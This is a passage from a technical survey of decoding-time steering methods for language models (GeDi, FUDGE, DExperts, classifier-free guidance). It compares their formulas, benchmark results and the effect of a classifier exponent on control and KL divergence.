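The length correction probably explains much of this. Dividing by t brings the class probabilities closer together, which weakens the weighting in long texts. It doesn't change their order, and the filter sorts tokens by that order, so the filter's effect doesn't fade. That effect is also easier to bound. If the filter acts alone and keeps at least 30% of the base model's probability, it can't multiply any token's probability by more than about 3.3, and the KL divergence at that step is at most log(1/0.3),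 or about 1.2 nats. For sentiment, most of the steering came from the filter, and the exponent added little. Weighting mattered more for avoiding toxic text.

### Training the guide

For the guide, Krause and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium further on labeled text. Next-word training, which produced CTRL, is an indirect way to get a classifier, because most words in a review are about equally likely whether or not the reviewer liked the film.

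Statisticians call this kind of classifier generative because it models the text itself. A discriminative classifier learns p(label | text) directly. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds on nine labeled text datasets, training every model from scratch. Among 12-layer models, generative classifiers that predict text word by word did better than discriminative ones when labeled examples were scarce. Among one-layer models, only the discriminative classifier kept improving with more data. Kasa and colleagues also describe a generative design that needs less computation because it puts the label after the text and classifies the text in one pass. This design would not help GeDi, because the label would have to come after each candidate token in turn, which again takes one pass per candidate.

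The preprint combined both kinds of training in one loss:

L = λ L_g + (1 − λ) L_d

The generative loss L_g is the average negative log-probability of the words given the label. The discriminative loss L_d is the average negative log-probability of the correct label given the text. The program computes the label's probability from the guide by Bayes' rule. With λ = 1, training uses only the generative loss.

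According to Salesforce, the hybrid loss made the guide a significantly more accurate classifier. It also improved *label fidelity*, the share of steered texts that an external classifier assigns to the requested class, from 75.3% at λ = 1 to between 79% and 82% at lower values of λ. The guide's own perplexity probably gets worse, because less of the training goes into predicting words, but this matters less for a guide than for a model that writes, since steering uses only the contrast between the guide's two predictions.

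Even so, the published version went back to purely generative training, and its sentiment guide still reached a label fidelity of 96% or more. Strong control was therefore possible without the discriminative loss, though the tests differ, so the figures don't show that the loss was useless.

| | *GeDi* preprint | Krause and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length correction | α/t | 1/t |
| Class priors | from biases b_c | equal |
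| Training loss | generative and discriminative | generative only |
| Filter | keeps a share ρ, plus tokens above τ | keeps a share 1 − ρ |
| Exponent ω | 30 | 30 for sentiment, 150 for topics |
| Choosing the next token | greedy only | greedy and sampling |

### Speed

Krause and colleagues timed the generation of 256-token texts on a V100 graphics card. GPT-2 XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, took 0.060 seconds per token alone, 0.095 seconds with GeDi and 3.116 seconds with PPLM. GeDi added about 60% to the running time and was 33 times as fast as PPLM. PPLM also takes longer per token as the passage grows, because it revises the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. Madotto and colleagues reported a much longer time per token for PPLM, but they used a different model and setup, so the ratio measured on one machine is more informative than the absolute times.

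The extra computation GeDi requires depends on the size of the guide, not the base model, so it matters less with larger models. GeDi uses only the base model's output probabilities, so Krause and colleagues could use the same small guide to steer GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, through OpenAI's public interface. The interface returned probabilities for only the 100 most probable tokens, so they reweighted those and discarded the rest. PPLM can't run this way because it needs the model's activations and gradients. GeDi does require both models to divide text into the same tokens, since it multiplies their probabilities token by token.

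### Sentiment on book prompts

The main sentiment experiment tested whether a guide trained on film reviews could control the tone of fiction. Krause and colleagues took 50 prompts of at least 150 characters from the openings of book chapters and used each method to continue them in both a positive and a negative tone. Three annotators rated each text from 1 to 5 for positivity, fluency and resemblance to a book. PPLM steered the same base model as GeDi, GPT-2 XL, with a retuned step size. The team also tested CTRL, with its control codes for Amazon reviews, and the guide writing without a base model.

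In this table, the first figure in each pair is for text steered toward positive sentiment, and the second is for text steered toward negative sentiment. The gap is the difference between the two positivity ratings.

| Method | Positivity | Gap | Fluency | Label fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi, greedy | 3.73 / 2.15 | 1.58 | 4.43 / 4.06 | 96% / 96% |
| GeDi, sampling | 3.82 / 2.04 | 1.78 | 4.35 / 3.88 | 100% / 98% |
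| PPLM, greedy | 3.70 / 2.57 | 1.13 | 4.37 / 4.21 | 76% / 78% |
| PPLM, sampling | 3.47 / 2.56 | 0.91 | 4.00 / 4.03 | 66% / 62% |
| Guide alone, greedy | 3.13 / 2.30 | 0.83 | 3.83 / 3.68 | 62% / 76% |
| CTRL, greedy | 2.85 / 2.87 | −0.02 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 48% / 48% |

GeDi had the widest gap. Its advantage over PPLM was statistically significant except for positive text with greedy decoding, where the two human ratings were nearly identical. The automatic classifier still gave GeDi 96% and PPLM 76% in that case. Both that classifier and GeDi's guide had learned sentiment from film reviews, and the team had used a RoBERTa classifier to help tune GeDi's settings. Label fidelity may therefore overstate GeDi's performance, and the human ratings are better evidence.

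The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the steering method, because GeDi's guide has 345 million parameters and PPLM's classifier has only a few thousand. Classifier size seems to matter. When Krause and colleagues replaced the guide with a small recurrent network that classified every candidate separately, label fidelity fell to 73% and perplexity rose to 16.6.

GeDi reduced fluency when it steered GPT-2 XL toward negative sentiment. The negative texts scored 4.06 for fluency, significantly lower than the 4.35 for unsteered GPT-2 XL with greedy decoding. They also read slightly less like books. Positive steering did not reduce fluency.

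The experiment supports the claim that the film-review style cancels out. Annotators thought that 61% of the texts from the guide alone resembled film reviews, and that 27% of CTRL's resembled Amazon reviews. The figure was below 5% for every other method. In one prompt, a woman called Tracy pulls up a chair for her visitors. The guide's own continuation soon mentioned "this movie" and praised the cast. In the continuation from GPT-2 steered by the guide, Tracy opened her laptop and planned a trip to New York.

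The choice of decoding method limits how far the results generalize. The preprint used only greedy decoding, with a repetition penalty of 1.2 that lowers the score of every token already in the text. Krause and colleagues preferred this combination because it gave the best text, and relied on varied prompts for diversity. But greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so these results don't show how often sampling from a steered distribution would produce a badly misplaced word. The penalty also suppresses repetition, a common symptom of steering too hard. The published version partly addresses these limits by adding top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, here 0.9. GeDi's control was slightly stronger under sampling, though the perplexity of its negative texts rose from 14.2 to 26.7. These runs still used a repetition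 penalty, but a smaller one of 1.05.

### Topics, including new ones

GeDi needs a wanted and an unwanted label, but a text can have any of several topics. Krause and colleagues therefore turned each topic into a yes-or-no question. They trained the guide on texts with a prefix, half with "true" and the text's real topic, and half with "false" and a randomly chosen wrong topic. To steer toward science, the program compares the guide's predictions after "true science" and "false science".

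This design also lets a user put in a new word to try a topic that the guide was not trained on. The guide starts out as GPT-2, so it already has a representation of words such as "space" and "fire". To test this, the team trained four guides on AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories, leaving one category out each time. The guides steered GPT-2 XL as it continued short openings of news stories, and a RoBERTa classifier trained on all four categories labeled the results.

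| Topic | Unsteered | GeDi, topic in training | Guide alone, topic in training | GeDi, new topic | Guide alone, new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 22% | 72% | 53% | 30% | 28% |
| Sports | 6% | 91% | 49% | 62% | 12% |
| Business | 4% | 55% | 35% | 36% | 10% |
| Science | 68% | 83% | 59% | 84% | 50% |

On average, GeDi produced the requested topic 75% of the time for topics the guide had trained on and 53% for other topics. When the guide wrote alone, the figures were 49% and 25%. Unsteered text also averages 25%, because the classifier assigns every text to one of four categories.

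The averages combine very different results across topics. Steering toward sports worked well even when the topic was new, but "world" rose only from 22% to 30%, perhaps because it is hard to tell from the word what the AG News category covers. Science was already the classifier's most common label for unsteered text, so its 84% overstates the effect of steering.

These figures measure only whether the text is on topic. For the preprint, human annotators also rated topic relevance and linguistic quality on the four news topics, and Salesforce reports that GeDi controlled the topic well and produced high-quality text. But text that is on topic can still be factually wrong. In a sample steered toward "history", a King Richard takes the throne in 1485 by defeating John Balliol at Bosworth. Richard III actually lost that battle, and Balliol was a Scottish king of the 1290s.

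### Later guides

Many current methods replace the attribute classifier with a reward model, which scores how much people would like a response, and they require the same kind of extra computation. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that most of these methods run the reward model separately on each candidate token. They trained one that scores the whole vocabulary in a single pass, which cut the average time to generate a text on a summarization task from 19.4 seconds to 2.99.

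Scoring every token in one pass could make a guide less accurate. The guide compresses the prefix into one list of numbers, typically around a thousand, and computes the scores of all 50,000 or so tokens from that list. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) shows that such a guide can't represent every pattern of scores. One example is a rule that forbids certain combinations of first and last names, so the right score for a last name depends on the first name before it. With enough names, the list is too short to encode the rule. The limit hardly mattered for sentiment and toxicity. Troshin and colleagues trained a one-pass guide to imitate a slower one that read each candidate separately, and it gave about the same balance of control and fluency.

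Newer methods also use the weighted product. *GenARM* (2024) trains a small guide model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so that its log-probability for each token serves as a reward. *UniARM* (2026) extends this to several preferences at once, with user-set weights. Its formula multiplies the base model's probability for a token by the guide's probability raised to the power 1/β, which plays the same role as ω. The guide's probability here is that of the token itself, whereas GeDi uses the probability of a class given the token, so there is no second label to cancel the guide's general tendency to favor certain words.

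GeDi did poorly in a recent test on newer models. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, used it as a baseline for their own method, which raises the scores of words typical of the wanted style. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, GeDi produced the requested one of three reading levels in 39.0% of texts, compared with 37.1% for prompting and 84.5% for the new method. On politeness, GeDi scored 22.1% and prompting 56.7%, with perplexities of 52.0 and 18.6 respectively.

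A score of 22.1% is below chance for three classes, and together with the high perplexity it suggests that the text was incoherent. Poor settings could cause this. Krause and colleagues needed an exponent five times as large for topics as for sentiment, so a value that works for one task can be badly wrong for another.

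## Two other sources for the attribute term: predicting the finished text, and comparing expert models

GeDi gets its attribute term from a small language model trained on labeled text. FUDGE, DExperts and classifier-free guidance also rescale the base model's next-token probabilities, but with terms from other sources. FUDGE uses a classifier to predict, from the text so far, whether the finished text will have the attribute. DExperts compares the predictions of two specialized language models, and classifier-free guidance compares the base model's predictions with and without a prompt.

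### FUDGE: forecasting the finished text

A classifier can judge whether the text so far has an attribute, or it can predict whether the finished text will have it. Suppose a line of verse must have ten syllables and rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables the line has no rhyme, so a classifier that judges only the present text can't help choose the next word. A classifier that predicts the finished line can favor words that leave room for a rhyme. In one line from Yang and Klein, "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear", FUDGE could have written "clear" straight after "That's", but it wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

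The step-by-step form of Bayes' rule needs the forecast, as noted earlier. It is an average over all the ways the base model might continue:

p(a | prefix) = Σ p(rest | prefix) × p(a | prefix and rest)

The sum runs over every possible continuation.

FUDGE, short for "Future Discriminators for Generation", uses labeled texts to train a classifier that predicts from a prefix whether the finished text will have the attribute. A formal text of 20 tokens becomes 20 training examples: its first token, its first two tokens, and so on, all labeled "formal". Suppose 100 training texts begin "The film was long" and 50 of them are positive. The classifier's loss on that prefix is lowest when it outputs 0.5, so it learns to predict a probability even though every label is yes or no.

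The classifier learns how its training texts continue, which may differ from how the base model would continue. For poetry and topics, Yang and Klein avoided this problem by training on ten million texts generated by the base model, GPT-2 medium. For formality they used sentences written by people, so the forecast was only approximate. GeDi's guide also forecasts in principle, because it estimates how often a positive text begins with a given prefix, but GeDi's length correction alters the result.

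FUDGE's classifier scores each candidate token separately, which would be slow for GPT-2's whole vocabulary. Yang and Klein therefore score only the 200 tokens that the base model ranks highest and discard the rest. In their topic test, scoring 100, 200 and 400 tokens gave success scores of 0.54, 0.59 and 0.61, so a longer list would have added little. But a token outside the top 200 can't be chosen, however well it fits the attribute. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) keeps such tokens available by giving each one the classifier's score for the prefix alone.

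### Couplets, topics and translations

In the poetry test, each method had to write the second line of a couplet from one of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, given the first. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence, and a program checked all three requirements. FUDGE used a separate small recurrent network for each requirement and added their log-probabilities to the base model's, which treats the requirements as independent. It weighted the classifiers as Bayes' rule does, with no exponent to strengthen them. An automatic grammar checker estimated the probability that each line was grammatical.

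| Method | Success | Grammar | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 medium | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

FUDGE succeeded twice as often as the fine-tuned model, but its perplexity was well above the base model's. Shakespeare's score is low because the checker rejects loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations. PPLM's classifiers predicted meter and rhyme very poorly. Yang and Klein suspect that the base model's last layer, which those classifiers take as input, doesn't hold this information in an accessible form. The test shows that FUDGE can plan ahead, though it isn't the best way to write couplets. Yang and Klein point out that a program could succeed every time by forbidding any word that breaks the meter or rhyme.

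In the topic test, which used PPLM's seven topics and 20 openings, the classifier predicts whether a given word will appear later in the text. A text about space needn't contain every word on the space list, so FUDGE sums the log-probabilities for the listed words and scales the total as if four randomly chosen ones had to appear. Yang and Klein measured success by counting how many distinct words from a second, hidden list of related words appeared in each text.

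| Method | Success | Grammar | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.22 | 0.81 | 37.1 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 medium | 0.28 | 0.74 | 24.9 |
| Fixed bonus for listed words | 0.14 | 0.59 | 33.8 |
| PPLM, no reranking | 0.48 | 0.78 | 43.1 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 0.79 | 40.7 |

Human judges also preferred FUDGE to PPLM. In direct comparisons, they found 74% of FUDGE's texts on topic and 45% of PPLM's, and rated fluency 4.16 out of 5 for FUDGE and 4.05 for PPLM. FUDGE generated all 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. Looking ahead helped FUDGE lead up to words on the topic list. In one text about space, it generated "a mysterious ship", which contains no listed word, and then described the ship landing on Earth, which was on the list.

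Perplexity was misleading for the fixed-bonus method, a simple form of weighted decoding. Its texts often just repeated the listed words, and people rated their fluency at 2.50, yet their measured perplexity was lower than that of ordinary GPT-2 text. When a different model, Transformer-XL, was used to score the same texts, their average perplexity was about 7,800.

The third test was translating informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. FUDGE's classifier had seen only English sentences labeled for formality. With a translation model that had no training on such conversations, FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.51 and BLEU from 17.0 to 18.0. With a translation model fine-tuned on them, formality rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and BLEU barely changed, from 22.0 to 22.2. The gains were small, and many of the edits only corrected punctuation or capitals. Rewriting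 the finished translation with a style-transfer model instead raised formality to about 0.97 but cut BLEU by more than half, because it lost much of the meaning. Yang and Klein didn't report perplexity or human fluency ratings for this task.

### DExperts: an expert and an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dispense with the classifier. They fine-tune one copy of a language model on text with the attribute, the *expert*, and another on text with the opposite attribute, the *anti-expert*. At each step, the program adds the difference between their logits to those of the base model:

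steered distribution = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the control strength. Since only differences between logits matter, the rule is equivalent to

steered probability ∝ p(token | prefix) × [p⁺(token | prefix) / p⁻(token | prefix)]^α

The fraction is a *likelihood ratio*. It measures how many times more probable the token is in text with the attribute than in text with the opposite one. GeDi computes the same two probabilities but converts them into a *posterior*, the probability of the attribute given the text. Write r for the token's likelihood ratio and R for the ratio of the whole prefix. If both classes are equally common, and before any length correction,

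posterior = R r / (1 + R r)

The product R r is the odds of the attribute. R is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the DExperts rule. With exponents of 1, GeDi therefore multiplies the base model's probability by the *probability* of the attribute, while DExperts multiplies it by the *odds*.

The two behave very differently for words that strongly suggest the attribute. This table reuses the ratios from "The party was" and adds an invented one for "sublime":

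| Next word | Likelihood ratio | Posterior, neutral prefix (R = 1) | Posterior, positive prefix (R = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.11 | 0.100 | 0.991 |
| okay | 1 | 0.500 | 0.999 |
| amazing | 9 | 0.900 | 0.9999 |
| sublime | 99 | 0.990 | 0.99999 |

The ratio is eleven times as large for "sublime" as for "amazing", but the posterior after a neutral prefix is only a tenth larger, because it can't exceed 1. With an exponent of 1, GeDi can therefore favor a positive word over a neutral one by a factor of two at most. It can suppress negative words without such a limit, because a posterior can fall as close to zero as a ratio can. In the earlier four-word example, GeDi raised the probability of "amazing" from 0.20 to 0.385, while the likelihood ratio with α = 1 would raise it to 0.766.

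After a clearly positive prefix, the posteriors of "awful" and "amazing" are so close that even an exponent of 30 favors "amazing" by a factor of only 1.3. The DExperts ratio with α = 3.2, the value that Liu and colleagues chose for sentiment, favors it by a factor of 1.3 million. The close posteriors are correct under Bayes' rule, because if the finished text is almost certain to be positive, one "awful" hardly changes that. GeDi's length correction counteracts this effect. DExperts steers just as strongly after such a prefix, which should help it maintain an attribute over a long passage but also makes it steer when there is no need.

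An unlimited ratio can also promote nonsense. A token with a base probability of one in a million and a ratio of 1,000 would, at α = 3.2, get a weight of about 4,000 and outweigh every sensible word. DExperts therefore applies top-p sampling to the base model before adding the experts, so the experts can't bring back improbable tokens. GeDi's filter instead removes tokens that fit the attribute poorly.

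### Sentiment results

Liu and colleagues designed DExperts partly to avoid toxic text, but they also tested it on sentiment. They fine-tuned experts on about 4,000 positive and 4,000 negative film-review sentences from SST-5 and used them to steer GPT-2 Large. They called a prompt neutral if the base model continued it positively about half the time, and negative if all 25 continuations were negative. The percentages are the share of continuations that a sentiment classifier labeled positive when each method steered toward positive text.

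| Method | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| DExperts, large experts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |
| DExperts, small experts | 94.6% | 31.6% | 42.1 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| Positive expert writing alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.0 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 |

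DExperts controlled sentiment better than GeDi at a lower perplexity, and small experts did nearly as well as large ones. Used alone, the positive expert did best on negative prompts, but it tended to turn every text into a film review. Subtracting the anti-expert removes the film-review style that both experts share, just as contrasting the two labels does in GeDi. Using only an anti-expert worked badly, presumably because moving away from negative text doesn't necessarily mean moving toward positive text.

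The classifier that judged the texts was also trained on SST-5, which may favor DExperts. But human judges also rated DExperts above every baseline for sentiment, fluency and relevance to the prompt when the task was to steer negative prompts toward positive text. When steering positive prompts toward negative text, GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment, but its texts were much less fluent and relevant.

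Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the models' probabilities directly works better than using them to estimate class probabilities. Their results are consistent with that but don't isolate the cause, because the two systems also differed in training data, exponents and filters.

### Guidance without a classifier

FUDGE and DExperts need training for each new attribute. Classifier-free guidance needs none, because it uses a prompt to describe the attribute. It comes from image generation, where systems had steered with a classifier according to p(x) p(c|x)^γ. Here c is a description of the wanted image and γ is the guidance scale. Bayes' rule makes the separate classifier unnecessary. Since p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c) / p(x),

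p(x) p(c|x)^γ ∝ p(x) [p(x|c) / p(x)]^γ = p(x|c)^γ / p(x)^(γ−1)

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied this to language models, with c as the prompt. The program runs the model twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and gives each token the score

log p(token | text so far) + γ [log p(token | prompt, text so far) − log p(token | text so far)]

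The bracket acts as an implied classifier, which estimates how strongly a token suggests that this prompt came before the text. The guidance scale γ is its exponent. The model ignores the prompt at γ = 0, follows it as in ordinary prompting at γ = 1, and exaggerates its effect at higher values. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.03 without the prompt and 0.09 with it. At γ = 1.5 its weight is 0.03 × 3^1.5, or about 0.156, before rescaling. The classifier interpretation holds for each next-token distribution but is generally wrong for whole outputs, as *Progress by Pieces* (2025) notes about image generation.

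In DExperts' terms, the prompted model is the expert, and the unprompted model is both the base and the anti-expert. Users can also replace the unprompted run with one that uses a *negative prompt*, which describes what they don't want.

Whether such a term levels off depends on what the wanted text is compared with. If we divide a word's probability in positive text by its average probability in positive and negative text, we get twice GeDi's posterior for a neutral prefix, which can't exceed 2. DExperts' ratio has no limit because it divides by the probability in negative text alone. Guidance compares with an unprompted language model, which roughly averages over a vast number of possible contexts. Any one prompt has such a tiny share in that average that the limit is too high to matter, so guidance behaves like DExperts.

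Sanchez and colleagues tested γ = 1.5 on nine question-answering and text-completion benchmarks. On LAMBADA, where models predict the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3% for LLaMA-7B and from 32.6% to 44.6% for the smallest GPT-2. All four LLaMA models got worse on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and the yes-or-no benchmark BoolQ, although Sanchez and colleagues describe the gains as consistent except on two other benchmarks.

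Higher values of γ made results worse. A 350-million-parameter programming model solved 11.0% of tasks on the first try without guidance, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. Given 100 tries per task, it did best without guidance, since guidance makes the attempts more alike. Stronger guidance worked for style instructions. With a chatbot's default instructions as the negative prompt, human judges thought that responses generated at γ = 3 followed a new instruction, such as to write a sad response, better than those from ordinary prompting in 75% of comparisons. The responses' relevance to the user's question began to decline only at γ = 4.

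### Guidance on newer models

Recent experiments show that guidance still strengthens the effect of prompts in instruction-trained models, and still does damage when set too high. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) contrasted a custom system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) with the default in five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their strength setting equals γ − 1, but the figures here use γ.

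On IFEval, a benchmark of precise instructions about things like length and format, γ = 2 raised the strict accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 71.8% to 80.3%. The other four models gained between 1 and 3 points. At γ = 3, four of the five did worse than with no guidance.

Guidance had its largest effects where the prompt conflicted with the model's training to be helpful. When prompted to play a student who was weak at math, Qwen 2.5 14B still solved 91% of the problems without guidance, but only 11% at γ = 3. Its accuracy when playing a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%, so some of the change was general damage. In another test, where the prompt restricted each model to one subject, Llama at γ = 2 refused 61% of ordinary off-topic questions, up from 18%, but accepted only 73% of legitimate ones, down from 99%. Acceptance of legitimate questions fell in all five models in Dong and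 colleagues' table, although they write that it held steady or rose.

Training can make guidance redundant. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that guidance helped the standard Llama 3.1 8B follow system prompts on all their benchmarks, but did little or nothing for a version they had trained further on pairs of good and bad responses. Excluding tokens that were too improbable under the model, a safeguard similar to the one in DExperts, brought modest gains.

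The choice of which predictions to compare matters as much as the strength of the guidance. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) studied questions that a model should answer from a supplied passage, even if the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. The usual method contrasts the model's predictions with and without the passage. Across six models, this method raised the average score on contradictory passages from 60.3 to 68.1 but lowered it on ordinary passages from 74.7 to 72.6. At twice the strength, the loss on ordinary passages grew to 7.7 points. The likelihood ratio explains this loss. If the model already knows the right answer, the passage hardly makes that answer more probable, so the contrast favors other words. For example, when asked when the US hockey team won the Olympics, Llama correctly answered "1960" without guidance but "not provided" with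 it.

Lee and colleagues instead used two contrasts, each with its own strength. The first replaces the passage with an unrelated one, and the second tells the model to ignore the passage instead of using it. The method gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but took 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling.

Control may also weaken as the text gets longer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *LaPA²* that a model's attention to a label or prompt at the start of a text shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the text's length. When they tested Air-Decoding, a relative of GeDi, on texts of 512 tokens, the match with the requested sentiment fell from 92.5% in the first half to 74.9% in the second. Guidance should have the same weakness, because its two sets of predictions become more alike as the prompt's influence fades.

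Researchers still use these comparisons. *PromptCD* (2026) contrasts a prompt that encourages a behavior with one that discourages it. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts a model before and after its instruction training to write training data for other models. But guidance is still uncommon in the systems that run large language models, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026). The extra computation is one likely reason.

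### Where each method gets the attribute term

Dekoninck and colleagues show that FUDGE, DExperts and classifier-free guidance each use a weighted sum of log-probabilities. Each sum gives the distribution that minimizes a weighted total of KL divergences from its sources, where a negative weight pushes the result away from a source. DExperts, for example, gives the base model a weight of 1, the expert α and the anti-expert −α. PPLM doesn't fit this scheme because it changes activations instead of combining distributions.

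| Method | Source of the attribute term | Access to the base model | Setting for strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Gradient of a word-list score or small classifier | Activations and gradients | Mainly step size |
| GeDi | Posterior from a guide run with two labels | Output probabilities | Exponent ω, plus the filter |
| FUDGE | Classifier that forecasts the finished text | Output probabilities, top 200 tokens | None by default; number of required words for topics |
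| DExperts | Likelihood ratio of expert to anti-expert | Output probabilities | α |
| Classifier-free guidance | Ratio of prompted to unprompted predictions | Output probabilities from two runs | Guidance scale γ |

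## The exponent on the classifier

Bayes' rule gives the base model and the classifier equal weight. To steer more strongly, GeDi and many later methods raise the classifier's probability to a power ω before multiplying:

q_ω(x) ∝ p(x) × p(a|x)^ω

Here x can be a whole text, or a single next token with the prefix held fixed. Unless ω is 0 or 1, applying the exponent at every token generally gives a different result from applying it once to the whole text. The exponent's effects are easy to calculate for a single token.

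### From the base model to a single word

With ω = 0 the classifier has no effect, and q_ω is the base model's distribution. With ω = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. Values between 0 and 1 steer more weakly than Bayes' rule, and values above 1 steer more strongly. As ω grows without limit, all the probability goes to the candidate with the highest classifier score, however small its probability under the base model, as long as that probability isn't zero. The table continues the example of "The film was", steered toward positive sentiment.

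| Next word | Classifier | ω = 0 | ω = 1 | ω = 5 | ω = 30 | ω → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.459 | 0.102 | 0.000 | 0 |
| good | 0.80 | 0.300 | 0.440 | 0.644 | 0.033 | 0 |
| dull | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| superb | 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.087 | 0.254 | 0.967 | 1 |
| *Average classifier score* | | 0.545 | 0.665 | 0.807 | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| *KL from base model (nats)* | | 0 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 2.79 | 3.00 |

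As ω increases, "good" overtakes "long" as the most probable word at ω ≈ 1.09, and "superb" overtakes "good" at ω ≈ 10.4. Greedy decoding therefore picks "long" at ω = 1, "good" at ω = 5 and "superb" at ω = 30. The classifier scores "superb" only 1.19 times as high as "good", and the base model gives "superb" one-sixth the probability of "good". But raising 1.19 to the power of 30 gives about 170, which outweighs the factor of six.

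If several candidates tie for the highest score, they share the probability in the same proportions as in the base model. He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, derived a similar result for models that write text by filling in hidden tokens. When such a model generates a single token, stronger guidance moves probability from tokens that several classes share to tokens that only the wanted class uses, without changing the proportions within that second group. If the classes have no tokens in common, the strength of the guidance makes no difference, because the classifier's probability is always 0 or 1, and raising either to a positive power doesn't change it.

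### Three ways to read the exponent

The exponent can be read as an inverse temperature, since p(a|x)^ω equals exp(log p(a|x) / T) with T = 1/ω. Raising ω magnifies the differences between the classifier's log-probabilities, just as lowering the temperature magnifies the differences between a language model's logits. An exponent of 30 corresponds to a classifier temperature of about 0.033.

The exponent can also be read as repeated evidence. Suppose p(a|x) is the share of readers who would call the text positive. The probability that five readers chosen at random all call it positive is p(a|x)⁵, so q₅ is exactly what Bayes' rule gives for the attribute "five out of five readers call this positive", which is a reasonable target.

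Often, though, the classifier is uncertain because the sentence is unfinished. It may score "The film was long" at 0.5 because the sentence could continue with "and gripping" or "and tedious". Five readers of the finished sentence would probably agree with one another, so their opinions are not independent, and an exponent of 5 counts the same evidence five times.

The third reading treats q_ω as the best compromise between two goals. Of all distributions q, it is the one that maximizes

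ω · E_q[log p(a|x)] − KL(q‖p)

where E_q is the average over texts drawn from q. The proof takes one line. Write Z_ω for the sum of p(x) p(a|x)^ω over all x, which is the total that the steering formula divides by. For any q, the expression above equals log Z_ω − KL(q‖q_ω). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is smallest, at zero, when q = q_ω.

This connects steering with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. That method trains a model to maximize a reward r(x) minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the ideal result is the original distribution multiplied by exp(r(x)/β). Setting r(x) = log p(a|x) and β = 1/ω gives q_ω. Fine-tuning a model's parameters can therefore aim at the same distribution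 as steering its probabilities during generation.

Without the penalty, the ideal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, which corresponds to ω → ∞. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because people don't want a model that always writes the same thing.

### How fast control and divergence grow

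The quantity log Z_ω also shows how quickly the exponent takes effect. Differentiating it once with respect to ω gives the average of log p(a|x) under q_ω, and differentiating again gives the variance:

d/dω log Z_ω = E[log p(a|x)]

d/dω E[log p(a|x)] = Var[log p(a|x)]

A variance can't be negative, so raising ω never lowers the expected log-probability of the attribute. For the divergence, taking the logarithm of q_ω/p and averaging gives

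KL(q_ω‖p) = ω · E[log p(a|x)] − log Z_ω

Differentiating this produces three terms, E[log p(a|x)] + ω · Var[log p(a|x)] − E[log p(a|x)]. The first and last cancel, leaving

d/dω KL(q_ω‖p) = ω · Var[log p(a|x)]

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives the same two rates for any score in place of log p(a|x).

Dividing one rate by the other shows that, at exponent ω, the KL divergence rises ω times as fast as the expected log-probability of the attribute. In the four-word example, going from ω = 1 to ω = 5 raises the expected log-probability by 0.23 nats and the divergence by 0.60 nats. Going from ω = 5 to ω = 30 raises them by 0.17 and 2.05 nats.

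The variance in this example falls from 0.85 at ω = 0 to 0.15 at ω = 1 and 0.001 at ω = 30, so further increases have less and less effect. But if a rare kind of text has a very high score, the variance can rise sharply when ω becomes large enough to make that text about as probable as ordinary text, and a small change in ω then has a large effect.

These formulas don't show that fluency must fall. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a more general rule, which holds for any property f(x) with a finite average:

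d/dω E[f(x)] = Cov[f(x), log p(a|x)]

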